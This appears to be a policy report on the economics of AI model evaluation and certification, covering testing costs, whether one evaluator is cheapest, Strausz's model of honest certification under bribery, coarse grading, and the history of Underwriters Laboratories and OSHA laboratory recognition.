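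Long agent tasks are especially expensive. An agent can take up to 500 steps on each AA-Briefcase task. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives an average cost of $17.79 a task for that model and $22.30 for Fable 5, so running all 91 tasks once costs about $1,600 and $2,000 respectively.

An evaluator may also have to run each model several times. Claude Fable 5.1 has five settings for how much effort it puts into an answer, and Artificial Analysis found that they used between 13.1 million and 143.7 million output tokens, the word fragments that developers charge for. The run summarised in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* produced 110 million tokens on version 5 of the index. At the list price of $50 per million, the output alone cost about $5,500.

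The developer's prices determine much of the evaluator's bill. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis paid an average of $0.04 a task to test DeepSeek V4 Pro and $3.25 to test Fable 5, about 80 times as much. Developers can also give evaluators free credits, which make testing cheaper but leave evaluators dependent on the companies they are testing.

### One evaluator or two

Suppose, for illustration, that a suite of tests costs $2 million a year to build and $50,000 to run on each model, and that developers release 20 models a year. One evaluator pays $2 million + (20 × $50,000) = $3 million, or $150,000 a model. Two evaluators that each build a suite and test ten models pay $5 million between them, or $250,000 a model. Each further evaluator would add another $2 million, so one evaluator is the cheapest arrangement. Economists call such costs subadditive.

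The size of the saving depends on the assumptions. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Assumption | One evaluator | Two evaluators | Saving from having one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $3m | $5m | 40% |
| Two evaluators both test every model | $3m | $6m | 50% |
| Two evaluators share a public suite | $3m | $3m | 0% |
| Developers release 139 models a year | $8.95m | $10.95m | 18% |
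| Each model costs $500,000 to test | $12m | $14m | 14% |
| Five developers each need a $4m resident team | $23m | $25m | 8% |

Baack and colleagues counted 139 releases in 2025, so that figure is realistic for an evaluator that covers every developer they studied. A second evaluator becomes easier to afford as the number of models or the running costs increase, because the suite then accounts for a smaller share of the total cost. It becomes harder to afford if tests have to be replaced more often. If evaluators had to rebuild the suite four times a year, one would pay $9 million and two would together pay $17 million.

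A public test suite removes the saving from having one organisation do all the testing, provided someone keeps paying to maintain it. Kapoor and colleagues released HAL's code and logs, and in October 2025 they planned to maintain the project for the next two years. According to Liu, however, its code repository had been archived by July 2026. Evaluators can share a free test, but each would prefer that someone else maintain it.

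Resident teams change the calculation because their cost grows with the number of clients. In the last row of the table, one evaluator still saves $2 million by building a single suite, but that is only 8% of the total. If the teams work entirely with each developer's own tools and records, there is no suite to share, and five teams cost $20 million whether they belong to one evaluator or five. The two sides of the subadditivity formula are then equal, so a single evaluator saves nothing.

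A single evaluator might cost more than several. Its staff would work inside five rival companies, and it would have to keep each company's secrets from the teams at the others. But a team that learned how to find a weakness in one developer's monitoring could teach its colleagues the method. An evaluator with several clients gains only if such lessons are worth more than the cost of keeping the teams apart. Developers may prefer strict separation, which would prevent much of the sharing that makes a large evaluator cheaper.

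### Checking is cheaper than testing again

Even if one organisation does all the testing, others can check its work without paying to repeat all the tests. Liu examined two agent leaderboards, HAL and τ²-bench, over a few days using their published records, without running any agents.

One of the errors made a general-purpose agent look less accurate than a specialised one. HAL compared a general-purpose agent with one built for an airline customer-service benchmark, using the same nine models for both. The general-purpose agent scored 13 percentage points lower on tasks that involved the airline's database. But the grading software ran only if a conversation ended in a particular way. It graded 98% of the specialised agent's conversations and 51% of the general-purpose agent's, and HAL recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the remaining conversations under the same rule, the general-purpose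 agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the two agents tied.

HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors and added warnings to the leaderboard within about five weeks, though by 3 November 2026 they had not recalculated the costs. An outsider could find the errors because HAL published complete records of what its agents did. An outsider could not check a private test this way unless the evaluator shared the questions and logs. Keeping a test private therefore makes an independent check more expensive, as well as making the test harder to copy.

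### Does testing models help in auditing companies?

An evaluator might save money by offering several services. There are economies of scope when one organisation can supply two products more cheaply than two specialists could. For example, if testing models costs one specialist $3 million and auditing the developers costs another $4 million, an organisation with economies of scope could do both for less than $7 million.

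William Baumol's "On the Proper Cost Tests for Natural Monopoly in a Multiproduct Industry" (1977) showed that when firms sell several products, economies of scale are neither necessary nor sufficient for a single firm to be the cheapest supplier. For example, the cheapest arrangement might be for one organisation to run all the model tests and another to do all the audits, with nothing gained by merging them.

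Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts that the same organisation should both generate facts, such as measuring what a model can do, and analyse evidence, such as judging whether a company's case for its safety holds up. He thinks the two jobs plausibly need very different skills. He also expects the company to report most of the evidence and outsiders to produce only a small part, so the person who weighs it all will usually be several steps away from any one test. For example, he sees little benefit in having the people who try to break into a company's computers work for the organisation that makes the overall assessment.

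This is a judgement from someone who works in the field, not a measurement of costs, and there are reasons to think he underrates the overlap. A reviewer who has run agent tests is more likely to ask what share of the conversations the software graded. The two jobs also need some of the same access. An evaluator that has signed a contract with a developer, passed its security checks and learned how its systems work can use all of that both to test a model and to review the company's claims. METR does both with a small staff, so an evaluator does not have to be large to combine them, although that doesn't show that combining them is cheaper.

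Certifying a company's AI procedures probably has more in common with other kinds of certification than with testing models. A firm that already checks a company's information-security procedures could examine its AI procedures on the same visit, interviewing many of the same managers. Knowing the company's procedures is of little use for finding out whether a model can help someone make a virus. A large certifier could therefore have a cost advantage over a newcomer in certifying companies but not in testing models.

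Reviewing several developers also lets the reviewer compare them. Buck Shlegeris thinks such comparisons make more sense for reviews of evidence than for individual tests, but notes that they make developers less willing to share information. He classes METR's Frontier Risk Report as one that deliberately made developers very hard to compare. An evaluator that gives up comparisons to gain access loses one of the main advantages of having many clients.

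### Who has the means to evaluate

A barrier to entry keeps new suppliers out of a market even when they could do the work well. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who controls the computing power, access to models, test data, software and funding that an evaluation needs. It covers 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, and the roles of ten government institutes in three joint tests organised by the international network of AI safety institutes.

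Adan and colleagues distinguished control over the design of a test from control over the resources needed to run it. African teams led the design of eight of the 12 projects, but only two also had full control of their resources. Those two achieved a high degree of independence, while the teams that controlled only the design became at most partly independent. The link is partly a matter of definition, since the study counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

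Computing power was not always the obstacle. One of the two independent projects, by the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI, used about 20 hours on high-end processors, paid for by a charitable grant. The other, a South African study of the sentiment of social media posts, used university computers and paid cloud services and had no outside funding. In a Spanish-led study of ultrasound scans, African hospitals supplied images and researchers in Spain analysed them on a single consumer graphics card. The study needed no expensive hardware, but the hospitals lacked the expertise and authority to run it. These projects tested small or specialised models, however. An evaluator comparing frontier agents faces much higher bills, like those Artificial Analysis pays.

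Testing was concentrated even in the joint exercises, where governments tried to share the work. Singapore and the UK led parts of all three exercises and ran models in each, while Kenya and Canada have no documented role in running models in any. In the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and Singapore ran them on its own system. The public reports may leave out some of the work, and they don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role.

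Dividing the work this way can save money. In the second exercise, Singapore tested two models in ten languages on one system, using more than 6,000 translated prompts, so the other countries did not need to build their own. But people who knew the languages still had to check the results. The automated grader disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. A large evaluator can run the prompts more cheaply, but it still needs experts to check each language.

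Newcomers have a harder time securing access to models because it can end at any time. IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, relied on five short-term sources of funding and credits. Adan and colleagues examined the published terms of the programmes that such projects used and found that none renewed access automatically. Researchers had to reapply, often at the provider's discretion, and no commercial programme made public its rules on what they could publish.

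The study did not cover commercial evaluators, so it can't show how hard it would be for a well-funded start-up in San Francisco to enter the market. It does show why a small number of evaluators is weak evidence of a natural monopoly. If developers give lasting access to only two organisations, only those two can test unreleased models, even if ten could do the work at the same cost. More money for testing would not remove that barrier unless developers also gave more evaluators access.

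## Does the need to be trusted favour a single certifier?

One organisation may come to dominate certification, even without a cost advantage, because buyers have more reason to trust it. A client can offer any certifier money for a false certificate. A certifier that takes the money risks losing future business when buyers find out, and one with many clients has more business to lose.

In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004; journal version 2005) worked out when this fear is enough to keep a certifier honest. The cases behind the paper include the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the false accounts of the energy company Enron, and a German laboratory that performed 40,000 unreliable tests for mad cow disease, after which the government recalled the meat of 26,000 cattle.

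### Sellers, buyers and bribes

In the model, a new seller arrives in each period with one product and then leaves the market for good. The product's quality, q, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and a buyer who knew q would pay q. Only the seller knows q before the sale, and buyers learn it after using the product. Without a certifier, buyers would offer the average, 0.5, for every product.

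Now a certifier offers to measure the quality and publish it for a fee, p. Each inspection costs the certifier c. The best sellers gain most from an accurate report, so there is a cut-off above which sellers pay for one. The remaining products have qualities between 0 and the cut-off, so buyers offer half the cut-off for a product without a certificate. A seller exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way:

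cut-off − p = cut-off / 2

The cut-off is therefore 2p, and uncertified products sell for p. If the fee is 0.25, sellers in the top half of the range buy certificates and the others sell their products for 0.25. The certifier's average profit per period, π, is the share of sellers who pay multiplied by the margin on each inspection:

π = (1 − 2p)(p − c)

If inspections cost nothing, a fee of 0.25 gives a profit of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. No other fee earns more, so 0.25 is the monopoly price.

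The certifier could instead offer to certify any product as having the top quality, 1, in return for a bribe. A seller that would otherwise sell uncertified gets only p, so it would pay up to 1 − p. Better sellers would pay less, because they can earn a good certificate honestly.

A bribe of this size is worth only λ(1 − p) to the certifier, where λ is between 0 and 1. Bribes lose value because the parties have to disguise them. Enron, for example, paid Andersen no direct bribe but allegedly rewarded the firm with other lucrative work. λ was 1 when Sony Pictures invented favourable reviews of its own films and attributed them to a real newspaper, because the seller and the rater were the same company.

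Buyers trust the certifier until they find a product that doesn't match its certificate, and then they never trust it again. One false certificate therefore costs the certifier all its future profit. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one dollar of profit in the next period. The certifier's future profit is then worth δπ/(1 − δ), and it refuses the bribe if

λ(1 − p) ≤ δπ / (1 − δ)

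Putting in the formula for π and solving for δ gives Strausz's honesty condition:

δ ≥ λ(1 − p) / [λ(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(p − c)]

Suppose c = 0, λ = 0.1 and p = 0.25. The bribe is worth 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 to the certifier, which earns a profit of 0.125 a period, so δ must be at least 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.125) = 0.375. The certifier stays honest if it values a dollar in the next period at 37.5 cents or more today.

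### Why honesty needs a high fee

A certifier that charges only what an inspection costs has no profit to lose. Its threshold in the formula is 1, which no real firm can meet. Buyers therefore have reason to be suspicious of a certifier that charges too little.

Strausz also found that honesty sometimes requires a fee above the monopoly price. Uncertified products sell for p, so a higher fee raises what a seller gets without a certificate and reduces the largest bribe they would pay. Close to the monopoly price, a small increase in the fee hardly affects profit, so the smaller bribe matters more. In the example, the best fee for honesty is about 0.293, which lowers the threshold for δ from 0.375 to 0.368. Only a certifier whose δ falls between those two values would have to charge more than the monopoly price, so at these numbers the effect matters much less than the need for a healthy margin.

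### Dividing the market

Strausz proved, in his Lemma 3, that the lowest fee at which a certifier can stay honest works only if it serves the whole market. He gave no thresholds for markets with several certifiers, but his formula extends to them if n certifiers share the future profit equally:

δ ≥ λ(1 − p) / [λ(1 − p) + π/n]

In the example, the threshold rises from 0.375 for one certifier to about 0.545 for two and 0.75 for five. This is because each certifier has less future profit to lose, while a single seller can still offer any of them the same bribe.

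Sharing the market also raises the lowest fee at which a certifier can stay honest. If δ is 0.6, a sole certifier can stay honest at any fee from about 0.07 up to the level that leaves it with too few customers. Two certifiers must each charge at least 0.17, and three cannot stay honest at any fee.

This is why price competition ends with one certifier in the model. Suppose two certifiers share the market at a fee of 0.17. If one charges slightly less, it gets all the customers, and buyers still trust it because it now has the whole market to lose. They keep undercutting each other until the fee reaches 0.07, below which buyers stop believing any certificate. Only a certifier with the whole market can be honest at that fee, so only one remains. Sellers then pay 0.07 instead of the monopoly price of 0.25. Strausz calls honest certification a natural monopoly for this reason, although each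 inspection costs the same however many a certifier does.

Strausz's result assumes that buyers trust the cheapest certifier whose fee is high enough to keep it honest. If buyers can't tell how high that fee must be, certifiers may keep undercutting each other below it. Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate will end up "rubber stamping", as they say financial auditors did before the 2008 crisis. Strausz also assumes that each seller uses at most one certifier. An AI developer can hire several evaluators to examine the same model, so a cheaper rival need not take all of an evaluator's work.

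The case for a single certifier is also weaker when certifiers are patient. With a discount factor δ of 0.91, roughly equivalent to a 10% annual discount rate if each period lasts a year, as many as 16 certifiers could share the market and stay honest at a fee of 0.25. The need for trust would then do little to concentrate the market, unless buyers often fail to notice false certificates.

### When nobody finds out

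In Strausz's model, buyers always discover a false certificate, but users of AI may never learn that an evaluator was wrong about a rare danger. If an evaluator wrongly concludes that an AI model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, the error might go unnoticed because nobody tries, or because investigators never trace an attack back to the model.

If a false certificate has probability d of coming to light, the certifier expects to lose only d times its future profit, which changes the honesty condition. The table shows the lowest δ at which certifiers stay honest, with the other numbers unchanged.

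| Chance that a false certificate comes to light | One certifier | Two certifiers | Five certifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.375 | 0.545 | 0.750 |
| 50% | 0.545 | 0.706 | 0.857 |
| 10% | 0.857 | 0.923 | 0.968 |
| 1% | 0.984 | 0.992 | 0.997 |

A certifier with a δ of 0.91 would be honest in every case in the top two rows. If one in ten false certificates is discovered, it would be honest as a monopolist but not if it shared the market. If only one in a hundred is discovered, it would take the bribe even as a monopolist. The need for trust therefore favours a single certifier most when buyers sometimes discover the truth. When they almost never do, having a single certifier doesn't make it honest, and someone has to check its work directly.

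An evaluator can also make an honest mistake, which Strausz leaves out of his main model. Buyers who see a certified product fail can't tell whether the certifier took a bribe or missed a fault. If they abandon the certifier after every failure, they will punish honest certifiers too, but forgiving failures also protects dishonest ones. Strausz suggests that buyers would sometimes turn against a certifier on mere signs of bribery, much as members of a price-fixing cartel sometimes start price wars when they suspect each other of cheating.

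### Few clients that keep coming back

In Strausz's model each seller appears only once, so none can threaten to take its next job elsewhere. Frontier AI developers are few and release new models often. Suppose one developer provides half of an evaluator's future profit and would leave after an unfavourable report. If the evaluator reports honestly, it then keeps only half its future profit, and the threshold in the example rises from 0.375 to 0.545, the same as if it shared the market equally with a rival. How far developers can use this threat depends on what else the evaluator needs from them, above all access to their systems.

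Returning sellers can also build their own reputations, which might make a certifier unnecessary. Strausz considered a market in which m sellers take turns, each with a new product of random quality. A seller with a worthless product can claim top quality and gain 1 immediately, but it then loses the average of 0.5 it would have earned on each later turn. It stays honest only if δ is at least (2/3)^(1/m), which is about 0.93 for six sellers. With c = 0 and λ = 0.1, a certifier serving all six can be honest when δ is as low as 0.368, because it collects fees from all of them while each seller has to wait six periods for its next sale.

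The certifier's advantage also comes from its separation from the sellers. If λ were 1, so that a bribe kept its full value, the certifier would need a δ of at least 0.854. A seller alone in the market would need only 0.667, and the certifier would be easier to trust than the sellers only if there were at least three sellers. An evaluator that a developer can easily reward, for example with other contracts, therefore adds little to the developer's own word.

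*Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) describes a similar limit on sellers' own reputations in an online market. Buyers can rely on a seller's claims about cheap items, because the seller's reputation is worth more than it could gain by lying. Above a certain value, the seller could gain more by lying than its reputation is worth, and sellers of high-quality items do better by paying a third party to authenticate them. This suggests that a developer's own claims are least reliable when the most money depends on them. However, poor items can never pass authentication in this model, so it shows why buyers might want a certifier but not why they should trust one.

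### What a protected certifier can get away with

Strausz's certifier stays honest because all its buyers would leave after one false certificate. Barnett (2011), in *Intermediaries Revisited*, thinks this threat is unrealistic because users have learned how to interpret the certificate and don't know whether a rival would be any better. Their managers also have a personal reason to stay, since they are unlikely to be blamed for relying on the best-known name, even if it turns out to be wrong.

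A newcomer can't exploit a scandal quickly, because it needs years to build a reputation. The established certifier can therefore cut its effort until the harm to users roughly equals the cost of switching. Barnett calls this the certification paradox. Barriers to entry give a certifier profits worth protecting, so it has a reason to be careful, but the same barriers shield it from competition when it is careless. He expects moderate failures to recur even in the most successful certification markets.

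His objection can be expressed in Strausz's formula. If 80% of a monopolist's customers would stay after a scandal, the monopolist risks only a fifth of its future profit, and its threshold rises from 0.375 to 0.75. Five equal certifiers would have the same threshold if each stood to lose all its customers. Concentration gives a certifier more business to lose but leaves customers with fewer alternatives, and in this example the two effects cancel out.

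When Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, four other large audit firms could take its clients. The credit rating agencies also failed badly before the 2008 financial crisis, but Barnett found that no significant competitor had entered the bond-rating market by 2011, despite widespread criticism. Investors unhappy with the leading agencies had few alternatives.

Barnett also gave examples of concentrated certification markets. The Orthodox Union certified about 75% of the packaged kosher food in US supermarkets, and the Gemological Institute of America graded about two-thirds of all graded polished diamonds. In 2006, four societies that certify the seaworthiness of ships covered more than 70% of the world's registered fleet by tonnage.

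These figures fit the trust argument only loosely. Strausz's model predicts one certifier, but several of the mature markets on Barnett's list have more than one leader. Bond ratings have three, and audits of large companies have four. Shared yardsticks and high testing costs could also have produced this concentration. Barnett's proposed explanation, based on switching costs, only requires buyers to be more confident in the leading certifier than in its rivals, even if they aren't especially confident in it.

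Letting in more competitors would make it easier for users to leave a certifier, but it would also reduce the profits that give certifiers a reason to be careful. Barnett doubts that regulators have enough information to strike the right balance.

### Certifiers that don't distribute profits

Many leading certifiers are non-profits, which is unusual in industries where customers pay for a service. Barnett's explanation is that a non-profit's managers can't legally share out the surplus and can take only reasonable pay, so they gain less by neglecting their work, and customers who know this are more willing to rely on the certificate. Underwriters Laboratories, the leading US certifier of product safety, had a board of 18 trustees, none of whom could be affiliated with a manufacturer whose products it certified.

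Who owns a certifier can matter a lot to the public. American forestry companies sponsored the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which certified wood products, but it struggled to gain credibility. It later became a non-profit governed jointly by representatives of industry, universities and conservation groups.

In Strausz's terms, a non-profit has a lower λ, because its managers can't easily pocket a bribe. But a non-profit that charges little more than its costs also has a lower π. If both fall by 90%, the threshold in the example stays at 0.375. Non-profit status makes a certifier more honest only if its managers care about its future for reasons other than profit, such as their jobs, their professional standing or the organisation's purpose. This is plausible for evaluators whose staff joined because they worry about AI risks, but outsiders can't easily verify it.

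The same trade-off applies to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required American firms to separate auditing from consulting. Strausz warns that the law could make capture more likely, since it reduces the future income that an auditor would lose by being dishonest. But his account of Enron suggests that it could also make capture less likely, because Enron allegedly rewarded Andersen with other work. A ban on such work therefore lowers both the income an auditor stands to lose and the value of a bribe, and the model alone is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

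Non-profits also find it harder to raise money, because they can't sell shares. In Britain, mutual societies that shared information about customers' creditworthiness gave way to corporations, partly because of the cost of computerised databases. Underwriters Laboratories announced a for-profit testing subsidiary in 2007 to support its expansion. By 2000, large American accounting firms and investment banks had mostly given up the traditional partnership, in which partners were personally liable for one another's mistakes and couldn't freely sell their stakes.

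Barnett suspects that these changes made financial certifiers less careful, but he regards the question as open. Some of his strongest evidence comes from savings banks rather than certifiers. During the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, shareholder-owned savings banks failed up to twice as often as those owned by their customers. AI evaluators include both non-profits, such as METR, and investor-owned companies, such as Arena. The rising cost of running tests may push more of them to seek investors.

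### Honest certificates that reveal very little

A monopoly certifier can tell the truth and still leave buyers poorly informed. Strausz assumes that an honest certifier publishes the exact quality of each product. In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999), Alessandro Lizzeri instead let the certifier choose how much to reveal, and showed that, in a class of markets, a monopolist earns the most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard.

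Suppose a certifier facing Strausz's sellers approves every product that isn't completely worthless and charges 0.5. Buyers learn almost nothing from the certificate, so they pay the average quality, 0.5, for certified products. But they assume a product without a certificate is worthless and offer nothing for it. Sellers therefore buy certificates just to avoid this suspicion, and the certifier takes all their revenue. Without having to lie, it earns 0.5 per period, four times as much as when it reports exact quality for a fee of 0.25.

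A competing certifier could break up this arrangement. A seller with a product of quality 0.9 is left with nothing after paying the monopolist. If a rival offered to publish its exact quality for 0.2, the seller would keep 0.7. Lizzeri showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Dividing the market among several certifiers can therefore make their reports more informative, even though it also makes the certifiers easier to bribe.

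Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, extended the analysis to sellers who are unsure how good their products are. This is closer to AI, since a developer may not know whether its model has a dangerous ability. The certifier in their model can both reveal what the seller already believes and run tests that produce new information.

A monopoly certifier fully reveals sellers' beliefs about their products but limits its testing. In one example, the seller's product is of high quality with probability θ, and buyers who know θ will pay the seller θ² in total. The certifier offers the same meaningless certificate at many prices. A seller with a θ of 0.8 pays 0.64, and buyers infer its confidence from the price. The seller would gain nothing by pretending to be more confident, because it would have to pay exactly what the better impression was worth.

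The certifier earns a third on average if all values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Perfect testing would increase the total value of trade to a half, but the monopoly certifier does no testing. Sellers with good products gain most from an informative test because they expect to pass it, so if the certifier offered one to weaker sellers, it would have to charge the stronger ones less to stop them from choosing it too. In other versions of the model the certifier does some testing, but less than would be best for society. The result relies on the certifier charging the same fee whatever the test finds.

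### When a vaguer certificate works better

A certifier may issue pass-or-fail certificates even when it isn't a monopolist exploiting its position. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) considered a certifier whose only aim is to inform the public. It can't force sellers to take part, and applying takes time and money. A seller with a middling product won't apply for a grade that shows it is middling, but it may apply for a certificate that groups it with better products.

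The table shows how this works when quality is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and an application costs 0.4. The last column gives the average squared difference between a product's true quality and buyers' estimate of it, so a lower number means buyers are better informed.

| What the certifier publishes | Sellers who apply | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No certificates at all | None | 0.083 |
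| Exact quality | Top 20% | 0.043 |
| Pass, with a pass mark of 0.5 | Top 50% | 0.021 |
| Exact quality above 0.8, and a simple pass from 0.4 to 0.8 | Top 60% | 0.011 |

With exact grades, buyers learn everything about the top 20% but very little about the rest. Pass-or-fail grading halves the error because more sellers take part. The application cost in this example is high. Exact grades would beat simple pass-or-fail grades if it were below about 0.31. But the mixed scheme in the last row, adjusted to the cost, beats both at any cost for which exact grading works at all.

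The argument applies only if the certifier needs the seller's cooperation. Harbaugh and Rasmusen examined 174 voluntary environmental labels in wealthy countries and found that only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels did. The researchers didn't formally test the difference, since governments may require labels mainly for things that are easy to measure.

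Leaderboards have little reason to publish vague scores, because anyone can test a public model without the developer's permission. But an evaluator that needs access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records might persuade more developers to take part by publishing less detail or making developers harder to compare, as METR did in its Frontier Risk Report. A law requiring developers to submit to evaluation would remove this reason for withholding detail.

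Vague certificates can also discourage bribery. If every seller receives the certificate, as in Lizzeri's example, nobody would pay a bribe to get it. In *Informational opacity and honest certification*, Pollrich and Wagner looked for a vague certificate that still gives producers a reason to make good products. Quality in their model is either high, worth 1 to buyers, or low, worth nothing, and producers can spend money to raise their chances of high quality.

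Suppose a producer must spend e²/2 to make a high-quality product with probability e. A certifier that reports quality exactly earns most by charging 0.5. Half the products then turn out to be good, so it earns 0.25 a period. A producer with a bad product would pay a bribe of almost 1, so the certifier stays honest only if its discount factor δ is at least 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

Suppose that good products get the top certificate only two times in three. Otherwise they get the same basic certificate as bad products. Some basic certificates then belong to good products, so buyers pay 0.25 for a product with one. Every producer buys a certificate for 0.25, half the products are still good, and the certifier earns the same profit as before. The certifier could still sell a false top certificate for almost 1, but it would give up the ordinary fee of 0.25, so it would gain only 0.75. The threshold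 falls to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.75.

This improvement depends on buyers noticing when a bad product has the top certificate. If buyers noticed only one false certificate in ten, the thresholds would be nearly the same, at about 0.976 with exact reporting and 0.968 with the vaguer certificates.

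## Can many certifiers share one standard?

The certifier in Strausz's model decides what to report about a product and also inspects it. Different organisations can do these two jobs, with one body writing the requirements and any number of firms testing products against them.

A single written standard saves money and effort because it has to be written only once, just as two evaluators that use a public test suite avoid paying for two suites. Buyers have to learn the meaning of only one certificate, and certifiers that apply the same requirements can compete on price and speed. If three rulebooks each had ten certifiers, a buyer might have to compare 30 kinds of certificate. Testing offers smaller savings, because a laboratory needs more engineers and equipment as its workload grows.

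About 20 laboratories in the United States now test electrical products for use in workplaces, largely against shared standards. One laboratory dominated this work for most of the twentieth century, and it took three lawsuits to open the market fully to others.

### How one laboratory came to write the rules

By the end of the nineteenth century, the United States had more than five nationally recognised standards for electrical safety. PASS National describes this as a nightmare for manufacturers, electricians, insurers and consumers. Fire insurers had a particular interest in the problem because they paid for the damage when wiring failed.

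According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, the engineer William Henry Merrill started a testing laboratory in 1894 with two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional fire insurers' organisations. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and published its first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903. A laboratory has to decide what counts as safe before it can pass or fail a new kind of product, so writing standards grew naturally out of testing.

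Federal law later strengthened UL's position. Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970, and the agency's rules accepted electrical equipment certified by a nationally recognised laboratory "such as, but not limited to" UL and Factory Mutual, the testing arm of a group of industrial insurers. Other laboratories could qualify in principle, but they had no working way to apply because OSHA never put into effect the procedure it published in 1973.

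In Compliance Magazine's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995) tells how MET Laboratories, a small Baltimore firm, forced OSHA to open the market for equipment safety testing. MET sued in 1982, and OSHA settled the next year by promising to write new rules. In 1984 OSHA conceded that it had created a duopoly, which "may be a monopoly" because only one of the two laboratories tested some kinds of equipment. OSHA then missed its deadline for the rules, and MET sued again before a judge ordered the agency to finish them. OSHA's *Safety Testing* (1988) removed the names of UL and Factory Mutual from 23 provisions and set out how any laboratory could gain recognition.

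### What changed when other laboratories could compete

MET's certification staff grew from one person to 25 by 1992. By 1995 OSHA had recognised more than ten laboratories, and manufacturers could ask several for quotes. *In Compliance Magazine* reported lower costs and much shorter waits, though it gave no prices and wrote largely from the perspective of MET's founder.

UL still had at least 80% of the market for certifying finished electrical products. That share contributes at least 6,400 to the concentration index, more than three times the level that US competition authorities now call highly concentrated. UL's share of components was well over 90%. One likely reason is that a switch maker sells to many appliance companies, which may use different certifiers, so it benefits from choosing the mark they all accept. A certifier's mark can therefore have a network effect even when rivals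 test against the same standard.

OSHA also gave UL and Factory Mutual five years of temporary recognition, free of the checks it imposed on newcomers. MET could certify products only against a few dozen named standards and sometimes waited years for permission to add another, while UL could use a new standard immediately. Manufacturers cared about this because courts had held that they had a duty to follow the most current standards. UL probably also benefited from writing standards, since it would know about many changes before its rivals did.

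When the five years ended in 1993, OSHA let UL and Factory Mutual carry on while it reviewed their applications. MET sued a third time. OSHA's lead auditor had meanwhile found that some of UL's programmes, which relied on tests by its own customers, appeared to go beyond the rules. UL certified so many products that OSHA could hardly shut it down. In March 1995 OSHA issued an interpretation that let laboratories certify products using data they had audited but not produced (OSHA 1995).

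This supports Barnett's argument that customers cannot easily threaten to leave a dominant certifier. The regulator had the same difficulty here, because no rival could have taken over UL's work at short notice.

The number of laboratories has kept growing slowly. Intertek's *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020) counted 19 with OSHA recognition, and OSHA added a Japanese laboratory in July 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *UL Gets More Room to Test Products Under OSHA Rules* (2025). In 2022 UL split into separate organisations for research, standards and testing. The split is incomplete because the non-profit that writes the standards remained the controlling shareholder of the testing company, UL Solutions, when the company went public in 2024.

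### Choosing the friendliest certifier that buyers believe

Companies that can choose their certifier have a reason to pick a lenient one. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, explain why companies don't simply pick the most lenient. In their model, the sponsor of a product or technical standard chooses among certifiers that differ in how much they sympathise with sponsors. The chosen certifier studies the product or standard and decides whether to endorse it, and users then decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve, but users are more likely to believe its endorsement.

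Suppose the net benefit to users of a new product is equally likely to be any number from −6 to 4. The average is −1, so nobody adopts it without an endorsement. A certifier that cares only about users approves the product if its benefit is above 0, which happens 40% of the time. A friendlier certifier approves anything above −4, which happens 80% of the time. The products it approves have an average benefit of exactly 0, just enough for users to follow its advice.

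The sponsor chooses the certifier with a cut-off of −4 because users would ignore one with a lower cut-off, even though it would approve more products. Half of the products the chosen certifier endorses leave users worse off.

Sponsors with more attractive products can use friendlier certifiers. If the benefit ranged from −5.5 to 4.5, the sponsor could choose a certifier with a cut-off of −4.5 and win approval 90% of the time. A sponsor can also make its offer more attractive with a concession, such as a lower price. In the original example, a concession worth 0.5 to users would allow a cut-off of −5, which would also raise the chance of approval to 90%.

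A friendly certifier is therefore not necessarily a sign of a poor product. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, reports the pattern the model predicts. Bodies that leaned towards sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them, and the standards that sponsors brought to such bodies tended to be better. These are correlations, so they don't show that sponsors chose the bodies for the reasons in the model.

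Lerner and Tirole find that regulation can't improve on private choices when a standard is mildly attractive to users, and that partial regulation makes society worse off when a standard is attractive. For example, a sponsor that has to use a tougher certifier might respond by offering users worse terms.

The argument assumes that users know how friendly each certifier is. Buyers of AI evaluations often can't tell, as Shea Brown of BABL AI pointed out. Suppose users believe that every certifier has a cut-off of −4, but one approves everything. The sponsor will choose that one, and users who trust its endorsement will lose 1 on average.

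A shared standard makes this deception harder because the cut-off is public. The standard works only if its requirements are precise and someone checks that certifiers apply them. If it requires only "appropriate" testing, each certifier decides what that means, and companies can choose the most lenient certifier.

### When members use a standard against a rival

Whoever writes a widely used standard can shut a competitor out of the market. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote a safety code for boilers that 46 states had adopted. In the mid-1960s a small company called Hydrolevel began selling a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. The device acted after a short delay, unlike the one sold by McDonnell & Miller, which had long dominated the market. In 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer from its larger rival.

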